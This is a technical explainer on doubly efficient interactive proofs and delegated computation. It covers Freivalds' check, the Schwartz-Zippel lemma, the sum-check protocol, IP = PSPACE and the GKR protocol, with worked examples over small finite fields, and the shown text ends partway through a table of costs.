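# Doubly Efficient Interactive Proofs and Delegated Computation

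## What a doubly efficient interactive proof is

A doubly efficient interactive proof is a protocol that lets a computer that has carried out a long calculation convince a much weaker one that the result is right. The weaker machine spends little more time than it needs to read the input. The stronger one may do more work than the calculation alone requires, but its total work stays practical. The subject is part of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem requires. Its main application is delegated computation, where a client hands work to a server it has no reason to trust.

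*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, gives two examples of delegated computation. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home split radio-telescope recordings into pieces and send them to strangers' home computers, and a malicious volunteer can report that a piece holds no signal without analyzing it. A door sensor may have to check the digital signature on an access card but lack the computing power, so it asks a mainframe to do it, over a line that an attacker may control. In both cases the client could check the answer by redoing the work, but it doesn't have enough computing power.

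### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists call the server the prover and the client the verifier. Both know the input $x$. The prover opens with a claim, say that $f(x) = y$, and the two then exchange messages. The verifier tosses coins to choose its questions, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The protocol is an interactive proof for $f$ if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the prescribed strategy, the verifier accepts with high probability (in most of the known protocols, always).
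- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

The honest prover, which follows the prescribed strategy, matters only for completeness. Soundness must hold against a cheating prover that may follow any strategy and have unlimited computing power. Limiting the honest prover's running time therefore does not weaken the verifier's protection.

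A single run of the protocol can have a modest chance of catching a false claim, because repetition raises it. Goldreich's 2018 survey, *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, requires only that the verifier reject a false claim with probability at least 1/2. If the verifier runs the protocol $k$ times with fresh coins and rejects if any run fails, it accepts a false claim with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a trillion after forty runs.

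The verifier's coins are necessary because a prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance and send it as a single text, so interaction would add nothing. The coins need not be secret, though. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages are the outcomes of its tosses, and the prover is still constrained because it must answer each one before it sees the next. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any interactive proof with hidden coins has a public-coin equivalent. However, their conversion can make the honest prover's work infeasible, and Goldreich reports evidence that this is unavoidable. It is therefore an open question whether hidden coins help when the honest prover must be efficient. Every construction in Goldreich's survey uses public coins.

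An argument is a weaker kind of protocol that is sound only against cheating provers with bounded computing time, usually polynomial time. Arguments can therefore use cryptography that such provers don't have time to break. Their soundness then depends on an unproven assumption that the cryptography is hard to break, which a protocol called a "proof" does not need.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

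In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple check that shows how verifying a result can take less work than computing it. A client sends two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ to a server, which returns a matrix $C$ and claims that $C = AB$. The client draws a random vector $x$ whose entries are each 0 or 1, computes $Bx$, $A(Bx)$ and $Cx$, and accepts if $A(Bx) = Cx$. These three matrix-by-vector products take only $3n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$.

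Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the server returns 51 in place of 50. If the client draws $x = (1,1)$, it finds $Bx = (11, 15)$ and $A(Bx) = (41, 93)$, while $Cx = (41, 94)$, and it rejects. The draw $x = (0,1)$ also exposes the error, with $(22, 50)$ against $(22, 51)$. But $x = (1,0)$ gives $(19, 43)$ on both sides, and $x = (0,0)$ gives zeros on both sides. Two of the four possible draws catch the error, so the client misses it half the time.

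The check catches a false answer with probability at least 1/2, for matrices of any size. Let $D = C - AB$ be the matrix of errors. The client misses a false answer only when $Dx = 0$. Suppose some row of $D$ has a nonzero entry in column $j$, and fix every entry of $x$ except $x_j$. The product of that row with $x$ then takes different values for $x_j = 0$ and $x_j = 1$, so at most one of the two makes it zero. Spreading several errors across a row in the hope that they cancel does not help the server, because the argument holds for every nonzero $D$ and the server fixes $C$ before the client draws $x$.

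For a 2 by 2 product, one round of Freivalds' check takes 12 multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 8. The two counts are equal at $n = 3$, after which the schoolbook count grows much faster. At $n = 10{,}000$ the schoolbook method takes $10^{12}$ multiplications. Twenty rounds of the check take $6 \times 10^9$, about 170 times fewer, and accept a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

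Faster multiplication narrows this gap without closing it. The best established algorithms need roughly $n^{2.37}$ operations, and they pay off only for matrices too large for present-day computers. (In 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that the right exponent is 2.25, both as an upper and as a lower limit. Leading mathematicians have yet to review it. If it holds, multiplying is provably dearer than checking.)

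The server here does no work beyond the multiplication, and the matrix it returns is the entire proof. Some other problems are nearly as convenient. For example, a server that has found a perfect matching in a graph, a way of pairing off all the vertices along edges, can send the pairs, and the client can check them in linear time. But a server that claims no five members of a network all know one another has no obvious short proof to send, and interaction becomes useful for claims of this kind.

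### Why random points expose a false polynomial

Most protocols for such claims turn the computation into polynomials over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) under the usual rules. The simplest example is $\mathbb{F}_p$, the integers from 0 to $p-1$ for a prime $p$, where each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by $p$. In $\mathbb{F}_5$ the product $3 \times 2 = 6$ leaves remainder 1, so 2 serves as 1/3. A finite field keeps numbers from growing during a long calculation, and it lets the verifier pick an element at random with every value equally likely.

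A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ therefore agree on at most $d$ points, since each point of agreement is a root of their difference. For instance, over $\mathbb{F}_{101}$, $x^2 + 1$ and $3x - 1$ differ by $x^2 - 3x + 2 = (x-1)(x-2)$, so they agree only at 1 and 2 among the field's 101 points. A verifier that compares them at one random point wrongly concludes that they are equal with probability 2/101.

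The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. Let $g$ and $h$ be different polynomials in $m$ variables over a field $\mathbb{F}$, each of total degree at most $d$ (the total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term). If the verifier draws every coordinate of a point $r$ uniformly from $\mathbb{F}$, then

$$\Pr[g(r) = h(r)] \le \frac{d}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of variables, and the verifier can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing a larger field. Freivalds' check is the case $d = 1$. The product of a nonzero row of $D$ with $x$ is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of $x$, so a client that draws those entries from a field with 101 elements, and does all its arithmetic in that field, misses an error with probability at most 1/101 instead of 1/2.

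The lemma also makes small differences easy to detect. Suppose two people hold million-character files that differ in one character. Each person treats the characters as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree less than a million, and both evaluate their polynomials at the same random point in a field with about $2^{61}$ elements. The probability that the two values match is less than one in a trillion. Comparing the files directly at a few random positions would almost certainly miss the difference.

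### IP = PSPACE and its impractical prover

Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and then Adi Shamir, used polynomials to determine which problems have interactive proofs. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier, and PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE. A computation with $n$ bits of memory can run for about $2^n$ steps before it repeats itself, so a polynomial-time verifier can check the outcome of computations too long for it to follow step by step.

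One half of the equation is fairly easy to prove. Given the verifier's program, a machine can explore every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory, to find the prover's best replies and decide whether any prover would succeed. Proving the other half requires the sum-check protocol, which the next section describes.

These proofs are hard to use for delegation because the honest prover's running time is exponential in a power of the computation's memory. The standard construction turns a computation with $s$ bits of memory into a logical formula with on the order of $s^2$ variables, and the prover has to sum over all their settings, roughly $2^{s^2}$ of them. This matters less for problems that themselves seem to need exponential time, but the overhead remains when the computation is easy. A computation that uses only logarithmic memory finishes in polynomial time, yet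 with $s = \log_2 n$ the prover's work comes to about $n^{\log_2 n}$. For an input of a million bits, that is about $2^{400}$ steps, more than any server could perform. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that scaling the earlier protocols down to logarithmic memory still leaves provers that need more than polynomial time. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, finds the same limitation in the sum-check protocol when it is applied directly to general-purpose computations.

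Provers in cryptography avoid this problem by holding a secret, such as the factors of a large number they generated, which lets them run in polynomial time. This approach does not suit delegation, because when the client chooses the input, the server has no such secret and must find the proof from the input alone.

### The two bounds

In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues added a limit on the honest prover's running time to the definition of an interactive proof. For a problem solvable in polynomial time, the honest prover must run in polynomial time, and the verifier must run in time nearly linear in the length of the input. The proof must still be sound against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. The paper's subtitle, *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, refers to people without magic, because earlier theorists had named the all-powerful prover Merlin, after the magician.

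The prover's running time is bounded because a server has to run it in practice. A server that can do the client's computation in an hour should not need an infeasible amount of time to prove the result. Polynomial time is a loose standard, since it allows a prover whose running time is the square of the computation's, and later work has tightened it considerably.

Without the bound on the verifier's running time, the definition would be trivial. If both parties run in polynomial time, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide the problem by simulating them, so a verifier allowed arbitrary polynomial time could ignore the prover and compute the answer alone. The verifier must therefore be substantially faster than the computation, and nearly linear time is close to the minimum for a verifier that reads its whole input. For an input of a million bits and a computation of $n^3$ steps,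 the prover performs $10^{18}$ steps, while a verifier that runs in time $n (\log_2 n)^2$ performs about $4 \times 10^8$.

Authors use "nearly linear" in different ways. Goldreich distinguishes a strict reading, $n$ times a power of $\log n$, from a liberal one, under which a family of protocols qualifies if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, some member has a verifier that runs in time about $n^{1+\epsilon}$. Some later papers relax the verifier's bound to polynomial time, which is reasonable when the delegated computation takes longer than polynomial time, because the verifier still saves a great deal of time. The 2008 work also includes interactive proofs for every problem solvable in polynomial time, in which the verifier runs in polynomial time but is limited to logarithmic memory.

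### Circuit size, depth and uniformity

The difficulty of verifying a computation by these methods depends on both its running time and its structure, which theorists describe with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a new bit from one or two others. Its size $S$ is the number of gates, which is roughly the total work. Its depth $D$ is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the computation would take if every gate computed its bit as soon as its inputs were ready.

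To check whether eight bits contain an odd number of ones, a circuit can combine them one after another, using seven gates in a chain of depth 7. It can also combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one bit is left. This also takes seven gates, but the depth is only 3. For a million bits, the first design has a depth of nearly a million and the second a depth of 20.

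A verifier that runs in nearly linear time cannot read the description of a circuit much larger than its input, because reading all $S$ gates would take about as long as evaluating them. It therefore needs a compact rule for the wiring. A family of circuits, one for each input length, is log-space uniform if a program can generate the wiring using memory logarithmic in the circuit's size, which is enough to hold the labels of a few gates at a time. For such circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues built a protocol in which the verifier's time grows with the depth $D$ but hardly at all with the size $S$.

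## The sum-check protocol

That protocol and the proof that IP = PSPACE both rely on sum-check, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a long list of numbers. If the list has $2^{30}$ entries, about a billion, the verifier exchanges thirty short messages with the prover and then computes a single number on its own. The method works only when the entries are values of a polynomial, so the first step is to represent the list as a polynomial.

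### Low-degree extensions

A table of $2^v$ elements of a finite field $\mathbb{F}$ can be treated as a function $f$ from $\{0,1\}^v$ to $\mathbb{F}$ by labeling each entry with a different string of $v$ bits. A low-degree extension of $f$ is a polynomial of low degree in $v$ variables that equals $f$ whenever every variable is 0 or 1. The polynomial is also defined when the variables are other field elements, such as 5 or 31.

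The simplest choice is the multilinear extension $\tilde f$, in which no variable has an exponent above 1:

$$\tilde f(x_1,\ldots,x_v) = \sum_{w \in \{0,1\}^v} f(w) \prod_{i=1}^{v} \bigl(x_i w_i + (1-x_i)(1-w_i)\bigr).$$

The product for a bit string $w$ equals 1 at $x = w$ and 0 at every other bit string, so at each bit string exactly one table entry survives. A set of Georgetown University slides, *Lecture 3*, works this out for a table with the entries 1, 2, 8 and 10 at 00, 01, 10 and 11:

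$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + 2(1-x_1)x_2 + 8x_1(1-x_2) + 10x_1x_2 = 1 + 7x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2.$$

At the point (2, 3), which is not in the table, this polynomial equals 24.

Only one multilinear polynomial fits a given table. If there were two, their difference would be a nonzero multilinear polynomial that vanishes at every bit string. But if we choose a term of the difference with the fewest variables and set those variables to 1 and all others to 0, every other term contains a variable that is 0, so the difference equals the chosen term's nonzero coefficient. Other extensions exist if higher exponents are allowed. One example from the slides is $-x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + 8x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which matches the same four entries but equals 22 at (2, 3).

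Extensions magnify small differences between tables. The multilinear extension of a table with $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, has total degree at most 20, so if two such tables differ in one entry, their extensions agree on at most a fraction $20/|\mathbb{F}|$ of all points. A single-variable polynomial through a million values may need degree nearly a million, which is why these protocols use many variables. Some protocols label the entries with strings over a larger set $H$ of field elements instead of bits. Jin (2024) notes in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* that each table then has exactly one extension with degree at most $|H|-1$ in each variable.

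### One round for each variable

Let $g$ be a polynomial in $v$ variables over $\mathbb{F}$, with degree at most $d$ in each. The prover claims that

$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_v \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1,\ldots,x_v) = C.$$

The verifier has time to compute $g$ at one point but not at all $2^v$. The two parties proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$ in one variable. If it is honest, this is the sum with $x_1$ left open, $\sum_{x_2,\ldots,x_v} g(X,x_2,\ldots,x_v)$. The verifier checks that $g_1$ has degree at most $d$ and that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=C$. It then draws a random challenge $r_1$ from $\mathbb{F}$ and sends it to the prover.
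2. In each later round $i$, the prover sends $g_i(X)$, which should equal $\sum_{x_{i+1},\ldots,x_v} g(r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1},X,x_{i+1},\ldots,x_v)$. The verifier checks the degree again, checks that $g_i(0)+g_i(1)=g_{i-1}(r_{i-1})$, and draws $r_i$.
3. After round $v$ every variable has a value and there is nothing left to add up. The verifier computes $g(r_1,\ldots,r_v)$ itself and accepts if the result equals $g_v(r_v)$.

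The verifier cannot check $g_1$ directly, because each of its correct values is a sum of $2^{v-1}$ terms. Instead, it picks a random point and uses the remaining rounds to check the value of $g_1$ there. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum being checked.

Take $g = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$ over the field with 97 elements. Of the eight settings of the variables, two have $x_1x_2=1$ and four have $x_3=1$, so the sum is $2 + 4\times 2 = 10$. With $x_1$ left open, adding $Xx_2+2x_3$ over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives $2X+4$, which is the honest prover's first message. If the verifier's challenges are 5, 3 and 10, the run goes like this:

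| Round | Prover sends | Verifier's test | Challenge | Next value to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2X+4$ | $4+6=10$ | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | $10X+2$ | $2+12=14$ | 3 | 32 |
| 3 | $2X+15$ | $15+17=32$ | 10 | 35 |

The verifier computes $g(5,3,10) = 15+20 = 35$, which matches, and accepts.

### How a false claim fails

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. If it sends the correct polynomial, $2X+4$, the verifier rejects at once because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover therefore has to send a wrong polynomial, such as $3X+4$, which passes the test because $4+7=11$.

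The lines $3X+4$ and $2X+4$ meet only at $X=0$. If the verifier draws 0, the next value to prove is 4, which is correct for $x_1=0$, so the prover can answer truthfully from then on and the verifier will accept. Any other draw leaves the prover with another false claim. For example, the challenge 5 commits the prover to 19 when the true value is 14. The prover can pass the next test by sending $15X+2$, but the challenge 3 then commits it to 47 instead of 32. It can send $17X+15$ in the last round, and the challenge 10 gives 185, which is 88 in this field. The verifier computes $g(5,3,10)=35$ and rejects.

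The general argument follows the same steps. When a round starts with a false claim, the correct polynomial fails the verifier's test, so the prover must send a different one. Both have degree at most $d$, so they agree on at most $d$ points, and the random challenge hits one of those with probability at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$. Otherwise the next round also starts with a false claim. If no challenge in any round hits a point of agreement, the verifier ends up with a wrong value for $g$ at a known point and detects it. The prover has $v$ chances to escape, so

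$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false claim}] \le \frac{v\,d}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

In the example, $v=3$ and $d=1$, so the bound is 3/97, or about 3.09%. This is nearly exact, because a prover that gives itself one escape point in every round succeeds with probability $1-(96/97)^3$, or about 3.06%. With 20 variables, degree 3 and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the bound is below $2^{-122}$.

The degree check is essential because every function on the field with 97 elements is a polynomial of degree at most 96. Without the check, a prover could send a polynomial that equals 5 at $X=0$ and agrees with $2X+4$ at the other 96 points. That polynomial passes the sum test for 11, and the false claim goes undetected unless the challenge is 0.

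The prover must also send each polynomial before it sees the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send $45X+80$. In this field, the values at 0 and 1 sum to 11, and the value at 5 is 14, which is the true value.

The argument also applies to a prover that departs from the prescribed messages while defending a true claim. For the correct sum of 10, the prover could send $4X+3$ in the first round, since $3+7=10$. It must then defend a false value unless the challenge is 49, the only point where $4X+3$ equals the prescribed $2X+4$. *Lecture 3* states this stronger form of soundness, in which the verifier rejects with probability at least $1 - vd/|\mathbb{F}|$ if the prover departs from the prescribed messages at all. The proofs for computations that use little memory depend on this property.

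### What each side pays

The prover sends $v$ polynomials, each with at most $d+1$ coefficients, and the verifier sends back one field element per round. The verifier does work proportional to $vd$ and evaluates $g$ once. When $g$ is complicated, that evaluation takes most of the verifier's time.

In round $i$, the honest prover can compute its polynomial from $d+1$ values of that polynomial, each a sum of $2^{v-i}$ values of $g$. The number of terms in each sum halves every round, so the prover evaluates $g$ fewer than $(d+1)\,2^v$ times in total. Computing the sum without proving it takes $2^v$ evaluations. For 20 variables and degree 2, the prover evaluates $g$ about 3.1 million times to prove a sum of about 1.05 million terms, and sends 60 field elements. Later work has made the prover faster.

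Sum-check is doubly efficient when the number of terms is polynomial in the input length and the verifier can evaluate $g$ in nearly linear time. It is not doubly efficient for a sum over all settings of a hundred Boolean variables, because no prover can go through $2^{100}$ terms.

### The verifier's one evaluation

Until the last step, the verifier uses only the bound on the degree of $g$. Its challenges are random field elements chosen independently of $g$. In the last step, however, it needs the value of $g(r_1,\ldots,r_v)$, and the coordinates of the point $(r_1,\ldots,r_v)$ are almost never all 0 or 1. In the example, only 8 of the 912,673 possible points are bit strings.

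The values of $g$ on bits do not determine its value at such a point. For example, the two extensions of the table 1, 2, 8, 10 agree on all four entries but equal 24 and 22 at (2, 3). A verifier that could only look up table entries would have to read the whole table and compute the extension from it.

The verifier has three common ways to evaluate $g$ at the random point. If $g$ has a short formula, the verifier substitutes the random values and does the arithmetic. If $g$ is the multilinear extension of the verifier's own input, the verifier can evaluate it in time proportional to the length of that input. Otherwise, the verifier can ask the prover for the value and check it with another run of sum-check, as the GKR protocol does for each layer of a circuit. None of these methods is available in general when $g$ contains an oracle, a function that the parties can query but not inspect.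 A later section covers that case.

### From the permanent to PSPACE

Sum-check grew out of a protocol for verifying the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix, which Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) presented in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. The permanent adds up the same $n!$ products as the determinant, but without the minus signs. If a matrix of zeros and ones records which of $n$ workers can do which of $n$ jobs, its permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do. No known algorithm computes the permanent efficiently.

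Their protocol expands the permanent along the first row, which turns one claim about an $n \times n$ matrix into $n$ claims about smaller matrices. Checking all of these recursively would take the verifier too long, so it merges them two at a time. Given claims about the permanents of $A$ and $B$, it asks the prover for the permanent of $(1-z)A + zB$ as a polynomial in $z$. It checks the values at $z=0$ and $z=1$ against the two claims and then draws a random $z$, which leaves one claim about one matrix. If either original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. The process ends with a $1 \times 1$ matrix, whose permanent is its only entry.

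Babai (1990), in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, describes how quickly this happened. On November 27, 1989, Nisan announced by e-mail that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers that cannot communicate with each other. By December 11 the group had a protocol with one prover, which it circulated two days later. Shamir announced IP = PSPACE on December 26. Until then, theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs could verify little more than NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check without interaction.

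Lund and colleagues credit Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, with the version that counts the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which is a sum over bit strings. This version depends on arithmetization, which rewrites logic as polynomials. NOT $a$ becomes $1-a$, $a$ AND $b$ becomes $ab$, and $a$ OR $b$ becomes $a+b-ab$. For example, "($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND NOT $x_3$" becomes $(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_3)$. This polynomial is 1 on the three satisfying assignments and 0 on the other five, so its sum is 3. At the point (5, 3, 10) it equals $(-7)(-9) = 63$, which has no logical meaning, but the verifier can compute it in a few steps. The polynomial's degree is at most the length of the formula, so the error bound stays small in a large enough field.

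In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) extended the use of sum-check from counting satisfying assignments to deciding whether a quantified formula is true. Such a formula puts "for all" or "there exists" in front of each variable, and every problem in PSPACE can be translated into one. Arithmetization turns "there exists" into a sum over 0 and 1 and "for all" into a product, and the resulting number is nonzero exactly when the formula is true. For example, "for all $x_1$ there exists $x_2$ different from $x_1$" gives $1 \times 1 = 1$. Swapping the quantifiers makes the statement false and gives $0+0=0$. The parties then run sum-check, except that in a "for all" round the verifier tests the product $g_i(0)\,g_i(1)$ instead of the sum.

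Each product can double the degree in the remaining variables. After thirty "for all" quantifiers the degree can exceed a billion, and the prover's messages become too long for the verifier to read. Shamir solves this, as Babai explains it, by renaming variables. After each "for all", he adds a fresh copy of every earlier variable, with a condition that the copy equals the original, and uses only the copies from there on. No variable then passes through more than two "for all" quantifiers, so the degree stays proportional to the length of the original formula. The renaming at most squares the formula's length.

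The products can also give the final number exponentially many digits. The prover therefore begins by naming a prime of manageable size that does not divide the number, along with a short proof that it is prime. Both parties then do all their arithmetic modulo that prime. With these changes, the verifier runs in polynomial time.

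## The GKR protocol for shallow circuits

The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008, applies sum-check to a circuit one layer at a time. The prover starts by stating the circuit's output. The two parties convert that claim into a claim about the layer of gates below, and repeat this until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check alone. The verifier's work on each layer grows with the logarithm of the number of gates, so the verifier can check a wide, shallow circuit with a billion gates in far less time than evaluating the circuit would take.

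### Why the verifier cannot check gate by gate

A simpler plan would be to ask the prover for the two values that fed the output gate, then the four that fed those, and so on down to the input. Jin points out that the number of questions doubles with every layer, so a circuit of depth 30 would need about a billion. The verifier could instead follow one random wire at each gate and ask only thirty questions, but a prover could then lie about a single gate near the bottom, which the verifier would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching.

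The GKR protocol also follows a single path downwards, but it replaces each layer's list of values with the list's low-degree extension. Two lists that differ in even one value have extensions that differ at almost every point, so a check at a random point almost always finds an error.

### Encoding the layers

The protocol works on circuits whose gates add or multiply two elements of a finite field $\mathbb{F}$. Logic gates can be expressed this way. Goldreich, for example, builds circuits entirely from NAND gates, each of which computes $1-ab$ from bits $a$ and $b$. The gates must also form layers, with each gate taking its two values from the layer directly below. Adding gates that pass values along unchanged puts any circuit into this form and at most squares its size.

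Layer 0 holds the output and layer $D$ holds the input. Layer $i$ has $2^{s_i}$ gates, each with a label of $s_i$ bits, and $V_i$ is the multilinear extension of the function from labels to gate values. The circuit and the input determine every $V_i$, so a claim such as $V_3(r) = 17$ is true or false regardless of what the prover has said, even though the verifier never sees the values in layer 3.

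For example, a circuit with inputs 3, 2, 5 and 4 could multiply the first two, multiply the last two, and add the products. All arithmetic is in the field with 97 elements.

| Layer | Contents | Values | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one addition gate | 26 | $V_0 = 26$ |
| 1 | two multiplication gates | 6, 20 | $V_1(x) = 6 + 14x$ |
| 2 | four inputs | 3, 2, 5, 4 | $V_2(x_1,x_2) = 3 + 2x_1 - x_2$ |

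The wiring needs an encoding too. The function $\mathrm{add}_i(a,b,c)$ equals 1 if gate $a$ in layer $i-1$ adds gates $b$ and $c$ in layer $i$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathrm{mult}_i(a,b,c)$ does the same for multiplication. These functions are called wiring predicates, and their low-degree extensions, which keep the same names here, are the wiring polynomials. The example has two that are not zero everywhere. The output gate is alone in its layer and needs no label, so its wiring polynomial is

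$$\mathrm{add}_1(b,c) = (1-b)\,c,$$

which equals 1 for gates 0 and 1 in that order and 0 for the other three pairs of bits. The multiplication gates have

$$\mathrm{mult}_2(a,b,c) = (1-b_2)\,c_2\,\bigl[(1-a)(1-b_1)(1-c_1) + a\,b_1c_1\bigr].$$

On bits, this equals 1 only when gate 0 takes inputs 00 and 01 or gate 1 takes inputs 10 and 11.

### From one layer to the next

The wiring polynomials express each layer's extension in terms of the layer below:

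$$V_{i-1}(z) = \sum_{b,c \in \{0,1\}^{s_i}} \Bigl[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\bigl(V_i(b)+V_i(c)\bigr) + \mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,V_i(b)\,V_i(c)\Bigr].$$

When $z$ is the label of a gate, every term other than the one for that gate's two inputs is zero, and the remaining term equals the gate's value. Both sides are multilinear in $z$ and agree at every label, so they agree at every point. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) contains a computer-verified proof of this identity for a related protocol that also has gates for powers and constants.

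Goldwasser and colleagues allow wiring polynomials of higher degree, for which the right-hand side of the shorter formula may be wrong when $z$ is not a label. So they add a third sum, over the gates of layer $i-1$, weighted as in the definition of a low-degree extension. Sum-check then has 50% more variables, but the rest of the protocol is the same.

Suppose the current claim is $V_{i-1}(z) = r$. The parties replace it with a claim about $V_i$ in four steps:

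1. They run sum-check on the right-hand side of the identity, which is a sum over $2s_i$ bits. This ends at random points $b^*$ and $c^*$, with a value that the bracketed expression should take there.
2. The verifier obtains $\mathrm{add}_i(z,b^*,c^*)$ and $\mathrm{mult}_i(z,b^*,c^*)$. It cannot compute $V_i(b^*)$ and $V_i(c^*)$ without evaluating the circuit, so the prover states both, and the verifier checks that they produce the required value.
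3. The prover sends a polynomial $q(t)$ in one variable, which should equal $V_i$ along the line $(1-t)b^* + tc^*$. The verifier checks that $q$ has degree at most $s_i$ and that $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ are the two values that the prover stated.
4. The verifier draws a random $t$ from $\mathbb{F}$. The new claim is that $V_i$ equals $q(t)$ at the corresponding point of the line.

Steps 3 and 4 keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer. In practice the prover can leave out the two values in step 2, because $q(0)$ and $q(1)$ already supply them. After $D$ repetitions the claim is about $V_D$, the extension of the input, which the verifier can evaluate on its own in nearly linear time.

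If the circuit has many outputs, the prover sends all of them. The verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed outputs at a random point and starts from that value. A wrong list of outputs almost certainly gives a wrong value at that point.

### Following a false output downwards

Suppose the prover claims that the example circuit outputs 27. The sum-check for layer 1 is applied to $(1-b)\,c\,(12+14b+14c)$, whose sum over bits is 26. Setting $b=X$ and summing over $c$ only gives the correct polynomial, $26-12X-14X^2$. The prover instead sends $27-13X-14X^2$, which passes the sum test because its values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 0. The two polynomials agree only at $X=1$.

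The verifier draws $b=3$, where the prover's polynomial gives 56 and the correct one gives 58. The prover then sends $-110X-28X^2$ instead of the correct $-108X-28X^2$. The verifier draws $c=5$, which commits the prover to 11, while the correct value is 21.

Since $\mathrm{add}_1(3,5) = -10$, and $-10 \times 28$ equals 11 in this field, the values the prover states for $V_1(3)$ and $V_1(5)$ must add up to 28. The true values, 48 and 76, add up to 27, so at least one stated value must be false. Suppose the prover states 48 and 77.

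The line through the points 3 and 5 is $3+2t$, and $V_1$ on this line is $48+28t$. The prover instead sends $48+29t$ to match the two values it claimed. The verifier draws $t=10$, which reduces the prover's claim to $V_1(23)=47$, but the true value is 37.

The sum-check for layer 2 has four variables, because it runs over pairs of inputs with two-bit labels:

| Variable | Correct polynomial | Prover sends | Challenge | Correct value | Prover's value |
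|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | $78X^2+29X+62$ | $78X^2+39X+62$ | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| $b_2$ | $34X^2+19X+44$ | $34X^2+39X+44$ | 4 | 82 | 65 |
| $c_1$ | $53X^2+45X+89$ | $53X^2+28X+89$ | 3 | 22 | 68 |
| $c_2$ | $70X^2+49X$ | $70X^2+95X$ | 5 | 55 | 91 |

Every polynomial the prover sends passes the sum test against the previous value. The wiring polynomial $\mathrm{mult}_2$ equals 45 at the final point, so $V_2(2,4)$ and $V_2(3,5)$ must multiply to 71 to give 91. The true values are 3 and 4, but the prover states 3 and 56, whose product is 71 in this field.

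The line through the two points is $(2+t,\,4+t)$, and $V_2$ equals $3+t$ on it. The prover instead sends $3+53t$. The verifier draws $t=7$, which commits the prover to the claim $V_2(9,11)=83$. The verifier computes the true value, $3+18-11=10$, from the four inputs and rejects.

### The error over all layers

A false output can survive only if some layer turns a false claim into a true one. Suppose the claim about layer $i-1$ is false. The new claim about layer $i$ can be true in two ways:

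- Both values that the prover states for $V_i$ are correct. Sum-check must then have failed to catch the false claim. It has $2s_i$ rounds with polynomials of degree at most 2, so the probability is at most $4s_i/|\mathbb{F}|$.
- At least one of the two values is false, but $q$ happens to be correct at the random $t$. A wrong $q$ agrees with the correct polynomial on at most $s_i$ points, so the probability is at most $s_i/|\mathbb{F}|$.

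Together these give at most $5s_i/|\mathbb{F}|$ for one layer. If every layer has at most $2^s$ gates, adding up the layers gives

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false output}] \le \frac{5sD}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

The example has $s_1=1$ and $s_2=2$, so the bound is 15/97, or about 15%. A field of 97 elements is too small for real use. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, a 2026 paper that includes a specification of the protocol, uses the field with $2^{61}-1$ elements, which brings the same bound below one in $10^{17}$. The bound is proportional to the depth, so a circuit twice as deep needs only one more bit per field element for the same error.

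Goldwasser and colleagues bound the soundness error of their version by $7mD\delta/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $m$ is the number of field elements in a gate label and $\delta$ bounds the degree of the wiring polynomials in each variable. They choose a field with at least $700mD\delta$ elements, so the error is at most 1/100.

### The theorem

The main theorem applies to any yes-or-no problem that a log-space uniform family of Boolean circuits decides. For circuits of size $S$ and depth $D$ on inputs of length $n$, the costs are:

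| Resource | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in $S$ |
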